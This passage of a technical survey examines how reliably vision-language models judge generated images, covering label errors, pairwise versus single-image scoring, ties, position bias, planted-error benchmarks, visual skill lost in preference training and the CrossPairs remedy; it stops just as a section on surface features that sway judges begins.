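A judge can also lose points for a correct answer if the test's label is wrong. Kan and colleagues found that some of the roughly 1,700 pairs in GenAI-Bench, a popular preference test from 2024, had the wrong images attached or the wrong image marked as preferred. (The prompt set that Hu and colleagues used for best-of-N selection is a different collection with the same name.) Three experts relabelled the pairs, and the team kept only those where all three agreed with the original label.

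| Judge | All pairs | Verified pairs | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9% | 84.8% | 10.9 |
| RubricRM, 9B | 74.1% | 84.5% | 10.4 |
| HPSv3 | 70.9% | 81.0% | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 10.0 |
| UnifiedReward, 9B | 69.2% | 72.8% | 3.6 |

If a share e of the labels is wrong and a judge's true accuracy is a, its measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = a − e(2a − 1)

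If wrong labels alone caused Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop from 84.8% to 73.9%, about 16% of the labels would have to be wrong. The real share is probably lower, because the experts' check also removed pairs that were correctly labelled but hard to judge.

Even on the verified pairs, which judge does best depends on the benchmark. HPSv3 beats GPT-5.4 by about 7 points on both versions of GenAI-Bench but loses by about 7 on Multimodal RewardBench 2. GenAI-Bench's older images are probably closer to those HPSv3 was trained on. A judge's accuracy on one set of images may not hold on another, so a developer who wants to use a judge on a new generator needs test pairs from that generator.

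### Why rankings can be right when many verdicts are wrong

WeGenBench's checklist matched experts on only 66% of pairs but still ranked the generators much as the experts did. This was possible because a ranking averages over many verdicts.

Suppose people prefer generator A's image to generator B's on 60% of prompts, and a judge is right 70% of the time whichever image is better. The judge will choose A's image on

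0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%

of prompts. A's lead over an even split has shrunk from 10 points to 4, but A is still ahead. With 1,000 prompts, the judge ranks the two generators correctly about 99% of the time. With 100 prompts, that falls to 79%. If people prefer A on only 51% of prompts, which is roughly the gap between the top two generators in Arena's art category, even 1,000 prompts give the right order only 60% of the time.

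This works only if the errors fall evenly on both generators. Suppose instead that the judge likes B's house style, so it is right on 80% of the prompts where B's image is better and only 60% of those where A's is. Its overall accuracy is 68%, almost the same as before. But it now chooses A's image on

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 44%

of prompts and ranks B first.

*GenPuzzle* (2026), a benchmark that has image generators draw the solutions to visual puzzles, compared AI judges with people on 36 average scores, each for one generator on one type of puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro's averages had a correlation of 0.91 with the human averages and typically differed from them by 5.7 points. GPT-5.5's averages followed broadly the same order as the human ones but had larger errors, and Qwen3-VL's scores were much too high. The paper still recommends human review for ambiguous images.

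Changing the judge mainly affects the ranking of closely matched generators. *MDMR-Bench* (2026), which tests generators that work from several reference pictures, replaced Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.4 as the judge and kept the images and checklists the same. GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2 remained the top three, but the next three generators changed places.

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, a study from Arena, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used RL to improve the generator FLUX.2 [dev]. Its Arena rating, which is based on live human votes, rose by 69 points, which implies that people would choose the new version's image about 60% of the time. The team also had Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 compare the two versions on 1,000 prompts, using the judging instructions from Multimodal RewardBench 2. The new version won between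 57% and 66% of these comparisons, depending on the judge and on the reward model used in training. The judges agreed with people that the new version was better, but were less reliable about how much better. Gemini's figures are probably a little too high, because the team had used its verdicts to select the best of five saved versions.

Ban and colleagues applied an earlier, weaker training method to another generator, Ideogram 4, and the judges disagreed about whether the trained version was better than the original. Gemini chose the trained version's image 40% of the time, and GPT-5.4 chose it 58% of the time. When the team repeated the training with PickScore as the preference reward, the judges' preferences reversed, with Gemini choosing the trained version 52% of the time and GPT-5.4 choosing it 45% of the time.

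## Is it better to score one image or to compare two?

When the judge is a general VLM, comparing two images is usually more accurate than scoring each one separately. Single-image scoring takes less compute, is more consistent when the images are about equally good, and is still the usual choice for RL.

### The same judges, tested both ways

In *GenArena*, Li and colleagues had four small VLMs judge the same pairs of images in both ways.

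| Judge | Image generation, scoring | Image generation, comparing | Image editing, scoring | Image editing, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.1% | 60.5% | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, 9B | 48.2% | 54.7% | 68.3% | 87.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.7% | 61.9% | 53.4% | 75.0% |
| UnifiedReward, 8B | 64.2% | 67.0% | 75.0% | 73.3% |

The generation pairs come from GenAI-Bench and the editing pairs from EditScore-Bench. The three general VLMs improved on both. UnifiedReward, which had already learned from preference data, gained little on generation and got slightly worse on editing.

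Li and colleagues also report that small open models overtook the best commercial ones, based on GLM's 87.2% on editing against GPT-5's 75.5%. But GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only scored single images in this test, and they might have improved just as much if they had compared pairs of images.

### How much of the gain comes from ties

Qwen3-VL-8B graded the edited images from 0 to 10. It ranked 58.3% of the pairs correctly and 18.2% incorrectly, and gave equal grades to the other 23.5%. Li and colleagues counted ties as failures. The comparing judge had to pick a winner, so it could be right by luck on pairs it couldn't tell apart.

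Giving ties half credit, which is what a coin toss would earn on average, raises the scoring result from 58.3% to about 70%. This reduces comparison's lead from 25 points to 14. The lead is still large, but nearly half of the published figure came from how ties were treated.

The effect of ties can be even larger on text-to-image pairs. *Think Before You Score* reports that Qwen3.5-9B gave equal grades on 56.6% of the text-to-image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2. The model's accuracy is about 25% if ties count as errors, 53.5% if they earn half credit, and 59.4% if they are excluded. The paper's own Thinking Reward Model tied on 20.7% of these pairs. Its accuracy is 67.9% with ties excluded, as in the previous section's table, and 63.9% with half credit.

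These ties arise because the judge writes its grade, usually as a round number. Su and colleagues point out that such judges are mostly limited to a few discrete ratings, whereas an ordinary reward model returns a continuous score. HPSv3, for example, almost never produces a tie. *GenArena*'s results are therefore stronger evidence against grades written by VLMs than against pointwise scoring in general.

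Judges that compare two images also overuse ties when they are allowed to declare them. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B that option, it declared a tie on 39% of the editing pairs for which people had a clear preference, and named the right winner on only 55%. Without the option, it was right on 84%. If its other verdicts stayed the same, it was right on about three quarters of the pairs it had called ties, so it could often identify the better edit even when it had declared a tie.

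### Repeated runs and rankings

A VLM's answer can change when it sees the same images again. Li and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B five times on each pair and measured its agreement with itself by Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Comparing two images instead of scoring one raised alpha from 0.73 to 0.86 on GenAI-Bench and from 0.58 to 0.71 on EditScore-Bench. Ties probably explain some of this too, because a one-point change in a single grade can turn a tie into a win. A judge can have an alpha of 1 and still be wrong, if it makes the same mistake five times.

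*GenArena*'s best-known result concerns the ranking of seven image-editing models:

| Model | Place on Arena | Place by single-image scores | Place by comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT Image 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| BAGEL | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Step1X-Edit | 7 | 5 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings and n is the number of models. The squared differences from Arena's ranking add up to 36 for single-image scores and 8 for comparisons, which gives correlations of 0.36 and 0.86.

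However, the two methods also used different judges. GPT-4.1 produced the single-image scores, most of which Li and colleagues took from other papers, while Qwen3-VL-8B made the comparisons. The correlations are also uncertain because they're based on only seven models. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 0.9 for the first and from 0.3 to 1.0 for the second. In a separate test on up to 11 editing models, comparisons by the larger Qwen3-VL-32B correlated with Arena at 0.87 for basic edits but only 0.50 for combining several reference pictures.

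### Planting errors in good images

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on known errors instead of preferences. Its benchmark, FOCUS, starts with 750 text-to-image prompts and a good image for each, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image generated and people reviewed. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote an instruction to introduce one particular error, such as an extra chair or a shadow pointing towards the light, and Gemini 3 Pro Image followed it to edit the image.

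Annotators compared every edited image with the original. They kept edits that introduced subtle errors that should lower the score, and rejected edits that had failed or were too obvious. They grouped harmless edits separately. FOCUS has 1,844 text-to-image examples with a real error and 519 with a harmless change.

The four judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. When scoring single images, a judge missed an error if it gave the edited image the same grade, from 1 to 5, as the original. When comparing the two images, it missed an error if it didn't choose the original as the only winner. The table averages the four judges' results.

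| Method | Instructions | Errors missed | Harmless edits treated as equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring one image | Plain | 52% | 62% |
| Scoring one image | Generic rubric | 52% | 63% |
| Scoring one image | Named axes | 39% | 49% |
| Scoring one image | Named axes with rubrics | 38% | 46% |
| Comparing two | Plain | 33% | 28% |
| Comparing two | Generic rules | 33% | 27% |
| Comparing two | Named axes | 23% | 14% |
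| Comparing two | Named axes with rules | 23% | 14% |
| Scoring against a correct image | Plain | 27% | 34% |

Judges missed between 32% and 56% of the errors when scoring single images, depending on the judge and the instructions, and between 18% and 26% when comparing two images along named axes. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in most settings, though it may have had an advantage because it had also devised the errors.

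The design of the test favours comparison because the two images are nearly identical apart from the planted error, so the judge can find the error by looking for what differs. Two images generated separately from the same prompt differ almost everywhere, which makes an error such as a missing cup much harder to notice.

The measure for single-image scoring is also lenient, because any change in the grade counts as detecting the error. A judge that gave random grades from 1 to 5 would repeat its grade only 20% of the time, so it would appear to miss fewer errors than any real judge in the test. The harmless edits are needed as a check, because a random judge would change its grade just as often on those.

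### When neither image is better

Comparison did badly on the harmless edits. Judges could answer "both images are equally good", but those comparing along named axes treated only 14% of these pairs as equal. Some preferences may have been reasonable, because an edit could make an image slightly more or less attractive, but the annotators had decided that none of these changes should affect the score.

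Single-image scoring was much steadier. With plain instructions, the grade stayed the same for 62% of the harmless edits, but it also stayed the same for 52% of the images with a real error. Much of the steadiness therefore came from not reacting to changes of any kind.

When a judge picks a winner between two equally good images, the choice does no harm in best-of-N selection, because either image will do. In RL, however, the choice becomes part of the training signal, and the generator learns to reproduce whatever difference the judge happened to prefer.

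### Named axes, generic rubrics and longer reasoning

In FOCUS, the judge gives a separate verdict on each named axis, including prompt adherence, image quality, accuracy and completeness. The generic rubric only describes what earns each overall grade. For example, an image earns a 4 if it captures most of the described elements "with only minor issues". An image with one wrong colour can fit that description as well as the original does, and so get the same grade.

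With separate axes, the judge knows what to check and can lower one grade for a fault even if the rest of the picture is good. The judges' written justifications support this explanation. Khan and colleagues found that judges sometimes mentioned an error in the justification but didn't account for it in the score, and that they did this more often when scoring single images than when comparing two. The rubrics in the earlier section on written criteria were more useful than FOCUS's generic one because they named specific things to look for.

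Part of the improvement in single-image scoring comes from how missed errors were counted, though. With axes, an error counted as missed only if every relevant grade stayed the same, so a judge had several chances to register a change. Adding axes cut the share of missed errors by 13 points, but the share of harmless edits that left grades unchanged also fell by 13 points. The judges became more sensitive to harmful and harmless changes alike, with no sign that they got better at telling them apart. The evidence that axes help is stronger for comparison, where the judge had to favour the right image and the share of missed errors fell from 33% to 23%.

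More reasoning didn't reliably help. Khan and colleagues reran the most structured instructions with low, medium and high reasoning budgets, which limit how much a model writes to itself before answering. For text-to-image scoring, medium worked best, and judges missed many more errors on high. For comparison, low or medium generally beat high. The companies that make the models don't release the full reasoning, so the team could only guess at the cause. Perhaps a model that reasons longer finds more small differences to weigh against the real error. The main results all used the highest setting available, so the same judges might miss somewhat fewer errors with a smaller budget.

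### Position bias

Comparison also introduces position bias, the tendency to favour an image because of where it appears. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen VLM chose the best of a few generated images for each of 300 prompts. It picked the first image 44.8% of the time, while an unbiased judge would have done so 27.8% of the time. Replacing the labels A, B, C and D with arbitrary codes raised the figure to 51.8%, so the bias wasn't caused by a preference for the letter A.

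Average accuracy can hide how often a judge changes its choice when the two images are swapped. *Think Before You Score* tested VLMs on the image-editing pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2 in both orders. Qwen3.5-9B was right 51.3% of the time in one order and 51.5% in the other, but it chose a different image after the swap on 54.7% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Qwen3-VL-8B changed its choice on 44.1% of the pairs, and the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B on 25.5%. Order also affects judges of text. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that swapping two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of forced choices, depending on the judge.

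The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders, as Multimodal RewardBench 2 does. Li and colleagues also do this and give each image half a win if the two verdicts differ.

Suppose two images are equally good, and being shown first adds 0.5 to an image's score on the Bradley–Terry scale. The judge then picks the first image 62% of the time. If the judge compares the images once in each order and its two verdicts are independent, each image wins both times with probability 0.62 × 0.38, or about 24%. The verdicts disagree the other 53% of the time, and the pair counts as a tie. Swapping the order therefore splits the false wins equally between the images but doesn't eliminate them. If one image is better by 2 units, it wins both times in 76% of cases and loses both times in only 1%.

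A verdict is also more likely to be reliable if it stays the same when the images are shown in a different order. In *When the Judge Acts*, the VLM made the same choice in every order for 46% of prompts. On those prompts, its advantage over a random pick was more than twice as large as on the full set. A developer could accept these verdicts and send the rest to people.

Training can also reduce position bias. *VisionQ* (2026) has judges compare the outputs of computer-vision programs, then tests whether they still pick the same output when every output moves by one place. The untrained VLM did so on 37% of questions, and the trained judge did so on 58%.

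### The cost of comparing everything

With 20 generators, comparing every pair takes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 comparisons per prompt, and judging both orders doubles that. A test with 1,000 prompts would need this many calls to the judge:

| Method | Calls |
|---|---|
| Score every image once | 20,000 |
| Compare all pairs in one order | 190,000 |
| Compare all pairs in both orders | 380,000 |
| Compare 10 random pairs per prompt in both orders | 20,000 |

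The last option pairs each generator with one other per prompt and changes the pairings between prompts. A Bradley–Terry fit can then rank all 20 because it doesn't require a comparison of every pair on every prompt. This option takes as many calls as single-image scoring, but each call is more expensive because it includes two images. Cost is therefore a weak objection to comparison when the aim is a leaderboard.

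For best-of-N selection, a knockout tournament finds a winner among eight images in 7 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. However, one wrong judgment can eliminate the best image early. If the judge picks the better image 70% of the time, the best of the eight wins all three rounds only 34% of the time.

A VLM can also rank all the candidates in a single call. *Looks Right, Works Right* (2026), a benchmark for generated app designs, hides the original design among the candidates and repeats the call if the judge ranks the original in the wrong place. This check requires an image known to be the best, and text-to-image prompts rarely come with one.

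### Why RL usually needs a score for each image

Many RL methods for image generators make a group of G images for each prompt and turn each image's reward r_i into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. *Think Before You Score* uses groups of 24 images. Scoring each image alone takes 24 calls per group, while comparing every pair takes 276, or 552 in both orders, and training repeats this for thousands of groups. Comparing each image with only a few others takes fewer calls, but an image's reward then depends on which images it was compared with. If verdicts changed with the order of the images, they would also give the generator contradictory feedback.

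Su and colleagues note that a developer can also use a single-image score outside the group, to discard every image below a threshold. A judge that only compares images would need a reference image to do this.

RL can still use comparisons. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev on groups of eight images, rewarding each image by its win rate against the other seven. They argue that single-image scores within a group are often nearly equal, and that dividing by their tiny standard deviation exaggerates meaningless gaps. For example, scores of 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.04 become advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as for scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

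Win rates don't remove this problem, because the method also divides them by their standard deviation. If the judge ranks the same four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Win rates help if comparing images lets the judge rank them more accurately, and they limit the influence of one image with an extreme score.

Training on comparisons between images raised the generator's score on UniGenBench, an instruction-following test that Wang and colleagues introduced in the same paper, from 61.3 to 69.5. Training on UnifiedReward's single-image scores raised it only to 63.6. But the judge that compared images, UnifiedReward-Think, also generates reasoning before it answers, so the larger gain can't be credited to comparison alone.

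Like most trained reward models, the Thinking Reward Model learns from pairs but scores images one at a time. During training, it writes eight assessments of each image in a labelled pair without seeing the other image. An assessment of the preferred image earns a reward if its score exceeds the other image's average score by more than 0.05 on a normalised scale, and a wider gap earns nothing extra. An earlier version gave larger rewards for wider gaps, which pushed the scores towards the two ends of the scale.

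## What do judges fail to see in an image?

Judges most often make mistakes about where things are, how many there are, and whether a body or object has a physically possible shape. They are much better at recognising which objects are present. These mistakes come partly from the VLM a judge is built on, but training on human preferences can make them worse.

### One image, two descriptions

The usual test gives a judge one prompt and two images. If the images differ in both looks and content, a correct verdict doesn't show which difference produced it. Su and colleagues turned the test around. They keep the image x fixed and offer a right and a wrong description of it. The reward model passes if

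r(x, right description) > r(x, wrong description)

For a photograph of a teapot to the left of a cup, the wrong description might put the teapot on the right. The picture is equally attractive whichever description it is paired with, so a judge that relies only on attractiveness has to guess between them and will be right about 50% of the time.

The team made these pairs from existing tests of VLMs. In Winoground, the two descriptions name the same things in different arrangements. WhatsUp and one part of CV-Bench test positions, and another part of CV-Bench tests counting. The table also shows how well each model predicts human choices on ImageReward's test pairs.

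| Model | Human choices | Winoground | CV-Bench, relations | WhatsUp | CV-Bench, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 55.4% | 53.5% | 48.9% | 57.8% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 56.8% | 51.8% | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 54.6% | 51.7% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 54.2% | 48.9% | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 66.9% | 79.1% | 85.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no preference training | 56.6% | 83.4% | 89.2% | 97.0% | 70.5% |

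The four older models perform close to chance on positions, but they can still recognise objects. When the wrong description added something that wasn't in the picture, ImageReward chose the correct description 96.1% of the time. HPSv3 is far better on positions, but it chose correctly on only 79.9% of those pairs, compared with 89.9% for plain CLIP.

### Visual skill lost in training

HPSv3 predicts human choices about 10 points better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B but scores 16.5 points lower on Winoground. Su and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B as HPSv3's base model and conclude that preference training destroyed much of its visual skill. However, Ma and colleagues built HPSv3 on the older Qwen2-VL-7B, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the two Qwen generations.

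Su and colleagues' own training runs are better evidence because they compare the same model before and after training. Qwen3-2B, a small VLM, was trained on ImageReward's preference pairs. Its accuracy in predicting human choices rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, but its average on eight fixed-image tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. The average for a second small VLM, SmolVLM2, fell from 76.1% to 69.4%.

One proposed cause of these failures is that preference pairs mix looks and content, so a model can predict many of the votes from looks alone. Training then strengthens the model's ability to detect good looks but does little to preserve its ability to tell left from right. HPSv3 was trained on a much larger set of pairs with the same flaw, which would explain why it is still weak on Winoground.

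### Three remedies that fell short

The team first tried changing the VLM less. They tested low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They also tried training only the last four layers of the language model instead of the last nine. Both methods preserved slightly more visual skill but predicted preferences somewhat less well, and their visual skill was still far below the original VLM's. Stopping early didn't help, since versions saved early in training did worse on the visual tests than later ones. The loss of visual skill therefore isn't just a result of training for too long.

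The second remedy was to blend the weights of the original and trained models:

blended weights = (1 − λ) × original + λ × trained

Preference accuracy was highest with no blending (λ = 1), and the blends' visual accuracy fell below a straight line between the two models' results, although in other fields a blend sometimes keeps the strengths of both models. Blends with little of the trained model were especially poor. One possible reason is that the reward head came from the trained model and was fitted to that model's signals.

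Third, the team dropped the reward head and trained the VLM to score images by its probability of answering "Yes" to "Is this a good image of:" followed by the prompt. The model kept most of its visual skill but predicted preferences about 2 points less accurately than one with an ordinary reward head. The formula may be partly responsible, because it puts the difference between two probabilities into the Bradley–Terry model. That difference can't exceed 1, so the predicted chance that people prefer the better image never rises above σ(1), or about 73%, even when the choice is clear.

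### Adding pairs that share an image

What worked was changing the data. Su and colleagues mixed the preference pairs with what they call CrossPairs, each of which has one image, a right description and a wrong one. To see why these help, split a score into two parts:

r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c)

Here a(x) is the image's average score over all prompts, which mostly reflects its looks, and m(x, c) is whatever depends on the particular prompt c. For an ordinary preference pair, the loss depends on

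[a(winner) − a(loser)] + [m(winner, c) − m(loser, c)]

and the model can reduce it by working on the first bracket alone. With a shared image, a(x) appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

m(x, right description) − m(x, wrong description)

In the still life with one green cup, the soft light raises the score for "two green cups" as much as for "one green cup", so it doesn't help choose between the two descriptions.

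The team made 37,444 new pairs, about a quarter of the final mix, without collecting new images or human labels. They took pictures with known contents from five existing datasets and wrote most of the wrong descriptions by rule, for example by changing "left" to "right", altering a count by one, or swapping the colours of two objects.

| Test | Qwen3-2B before training | Preference pairs only | Preference pairs and CrossPairs |
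|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices | 55.3% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Average of eight visual tests | 85.4% | 78.4% | 85.3% |
| Winoground | 75.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% |
| CV-Bench, relations | 87.3% | 78.9% | 74.5% |
| WhatsUp | 91.2% | 73.2% | 92.2% |
| CV-Bench, counting | 60.4% | 59.0% | 71.7% |

The average score returned to its original level, and the model predicted human choices as well as before, but results on individual tests were mixed. The model scored well above the original VLM on counting, recovered only about half of its loss on Winoground, and got worse on the CV-Bench relations test, even though two of the five datasets were about spatial relations.

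The form of the extra data also mattered. When the team used the same five datasets in ordinary question-and-answer form, the visual average was 82.2% and preference accuracy was 65.2%, both lower than with CrossPairs.

Some of the improvement on fixed-image tests may have little to do with vision. An ordinary reward model learns only to rank images for the same prompt. If it added 5 to every score under one prompt, its training loss wouldn't change, so it could rank images well and still fail a test that compares scores under two prompts. CrossPairs correct such offsets. They may also teach a model to reject odd-sounding descriptions, whatever the image shows.

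A test with one prompt and two generated images avoids both problems. On the alignment pairs from MJ-Bench, adding CrossPairs raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0%. Accuracy rose by 8.9 points on counting, 7.9 on spatial relations and 6.9 on actions, although none of the rules for writing wrong descriptions concerned actions. The model had therefore learned something about images that it could use in ordinary judging.

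### Better images from a better judge

Su and colleagues then used the reward model to pick the best of 50 images for each GenEval prompt. With the generator SD-Turbo, 64.5% of the chosen images passed GenEval's checks, compared with 62.4% for HPSv3, the next-best judge. With FLUX.1-Schnell, 78.1% passed, compared with 75.7% for plain CLIP, the next-best judge for that generator. With only four or eight candidates, the reward model's lead over the next-best judge could have been due to chance. The version trained without CrossPairs was usually only slightly worse at this task.

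The difference was much larger in RL. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 61.5% on GenEval after 50 rounds of training with the CrossPairs model as judge. With a judge trained on preference pairs alone, its score fell from about 46% after 10 rounds to about 39% after 50. A judge's blind spot affects every update in RL, so its effects can accumulate, unlike in best-of-N selection.

The team ran Stable Diffusion with few denoising steps and without guidance, a standard technique that makes a generator follow its prompt more closely. These settings produced poor images with plenty of room for improvement, so a well-tuned generator might gain less. Including CrossPairs in the judge's training didn't seem to make the images look worse. The LAION predictor gave the trained generator's images an average of 6.42 with or without CrossPairs. For a second generator, SANA, the averages were 6.41 with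 CrossPairs and 6.50 without.

### People and VLMs, attribute by attribute

CrossPairs target content that a short description can state. Descriptions rarely mention other faults, such as an impossible elbow. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images on six attributes and give an overall preference. VLMs rated the same pairs on the same five-point scale. The table shows the correlation between each VLM's ratings and people's.

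| Attribute | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Object adherence: the requested objects are there | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Composition: they are in the right places | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Anatomy | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetics | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Artifacts: visible generation errors | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Style | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Overall preference | 0.46 | 0.41 |

PickScore, which gives only an overall score, reached 0.50 in the last row, ahead of both VLMs. Human ratings agreed with each other more closely than with any of these models' scores. On a subset of the data, college students' ratings correlated with the researchers' ratings at 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the category. The low figures for style and artifacts may partly reflect noise in the human ratings, because raters often marked those attributes as not relevant.

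People's overall preference correlated strongly with every attribute except object adherence, while Claude's was closely tied to object adherence. GPT-4o's ratings of the separate attributes were barely related to one another, whereas people who disliked an image's composition, for example, tended to mark it down for object adherence too.

Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that people may care little whether an image contains the requested objects. That fits the earlier evidence that people vote for better-looking images. Possibly, though, both images usually contained the requested objects, so people had little difference to react to.

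### Bodies that can't bend that way

Parthasarathy and colleagues also built simple tests with known answers. For anatomy, they rendered 50,000 pictures of a 3D human figure, half of them with joints bent beyond normal angles. For composition, they generated pictures of two household objects and asked whether a stated direction was right.

| Test | Human evaluator | Best general VLM | Small VLM trained for the test |
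|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 78.2% | 52.0% | 57.6% |
| Composition | 99% | 75.2% | 91.2% |
| Style | 79% | 62.7% | 81.8% |

Training closed most of the gap in composition and all of it in style, but barely helped with anatomy. The VLMs often rejected energetic but possible poses, such as a person kicking a football or a runner seen from below. When the team asked for the joint angles first, the VLMs gave reasonable estimates, but their verdicts were right only 46% to 54% of the time. They could apparently measure a pose but not tell whether a body could hold it. Physical plausibility was also the hardest category of planted error for the newer judges that Khan and colleagues tested.

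These VLMs date from 2024, and a rendered figure with a bent elbow isn't much like a typical generator's mistake. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 newer VLMs on 475 generated images, each with one obvious defect such as an extra finger or a broken reflection. The VLMs answered four questions about each image: whether it has a defect, which part of the picture contains it, which box surrounds it and which description fits it. They also answered the first question about 356 real photographs.

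| Judge | Defects detected | Real photographs correctly passed | All four questions right on a defective image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 93.3% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 100% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 100% | 1.9% |
| People | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |

Sixteen of the 20 VLMs detected fewer than half of the defects, which the paper describes as below chance. That description underrates some of them, because random guessing would also report defects in half of the real photographs, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported defects in none. If missed defects and false alarms count equally, the small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was more accurate than the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reported defects in about half of the real photographs.

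GPT-5.4's 4.6% partly reflects a tendency to answer that an image has no defect. The model answered some of the later questions correctly much more often than the first, so it could sometimes pick out a defect from a list after answering that there was none. Specific questions may therefore help a judge with this tendency identify more flaws than a general request to look for them.

When asked specific questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem and reported defects that weren't there. The team had made 119 of the defects by editing part of a generated image, and they also asked the three later questions about the unedited originals, for which the right answer was always "none of these". Gemini 3.1 Pro got at least one of the three wrong for every original. As a judge in RL, it would penalise many sound images, while GPT-5.4 would do little to discourage a generator from drawing malformed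 hands.

### Have newer VLMs closed the gap?

The best VLMs of late 2026 are far better at basic visual questions than earlier ones, but they still make mistakes that most people wouldn't. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a model passes a group only if it answers every variant correctly four times in a row, 16 answers in all. Even a model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 85% of the groups.

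GPT-6.2 Astra passed 90.2% of the groups that test vision, Gemini 4 Neon 77.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 62.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the VLM behind the best published result on Multimodal RewardBench 2, passed 21.1%. That comparison exaggerates the progress, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a few earlier models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, had got wrong. Even so, much of the published evidence about judges comes from VLMs that are no longer the best available.

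Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%). The older reward models were also close to guessing on these skills. More than half of the counting errors were near misses, typically off by one, which matters when a prompt asks for two cups. Another VLM assigned the causes, and a second VLM agreed with it on 84% of cases.

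The 73% depends on the choice of questions, since 58% of them included a picture. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tested intuitive judgements about scenes, traced 53% of 8,573 failures to perception and 5% to abstract reasoning.

Counting looks even harder in *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from a different team at ByteDance. Three people had to answer each of its 2,876 questions correctly before it was included. The best of eight VLMs, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the questions within three tries, but only 27.5% of those about counting. These scores are low partly because the team removed questions that VLMs already answered reliably. They also came before any test of GPT-6.2 Astra on the same questions.

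Giving a VLM more time to reason barely improves its counting. Across the 18 models Kelly and colleagues tested, moving from low to the highest reasoning effort raised the share of groups passed by 29.7 percentage points for logical deduction but only 1.9 for counting objects. Many of the test images were AI-generated, so a judge that miscounts the cups in a generated image is unlikely to correct the error by reasoning longer.

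## Which irrelevant features change a VLM judge's score?

Text or boxes added to an image can move a VLM judge's score by about a point out of five, even though the image follows its prompt no better. Brightness and colour usually have a much smaller effect. Judges also respond to information outside the image, such as a false claim that earlier reviewers liked it.

These effects are a form of measurement error. For an instruction-following score,

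score = how well the image follows the prompt + bias + noise

Noise in a score varies each time the judge scores the same image, and it averages out to zero. Bias is a consistent shift in the score caused by a feature that shouldn't count. Researchers measure bias by changing that feature in many images and comparing the average scores before and after. This is difficult because the edit can also change something that should count. For example, brightening an image doesn't affect whether it shows a teapot, but it may make a midnight street no longer look like midnight.

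### FRAME: eight surface changes

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, built a benchmark called FRAME from 500 prompts and images. To get images of varying accuracy, they altered details in many of the prompts before giving them to the generator DALL-E 3, so a request for three flamingos in a meadow might produce four flamingos in a rainforest. People scored how well each image matched the original prompt, and the average was 2.57 out of 5.

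The team made eight kinds of surface change. They adjusted brightness and tone, added a black border, applied a beauty filter to faces, drew boxes around objects and added three kinds of text. Eight VLMs scored the images from 0 to 5 before and after each change. These examples show how much the effects varied:

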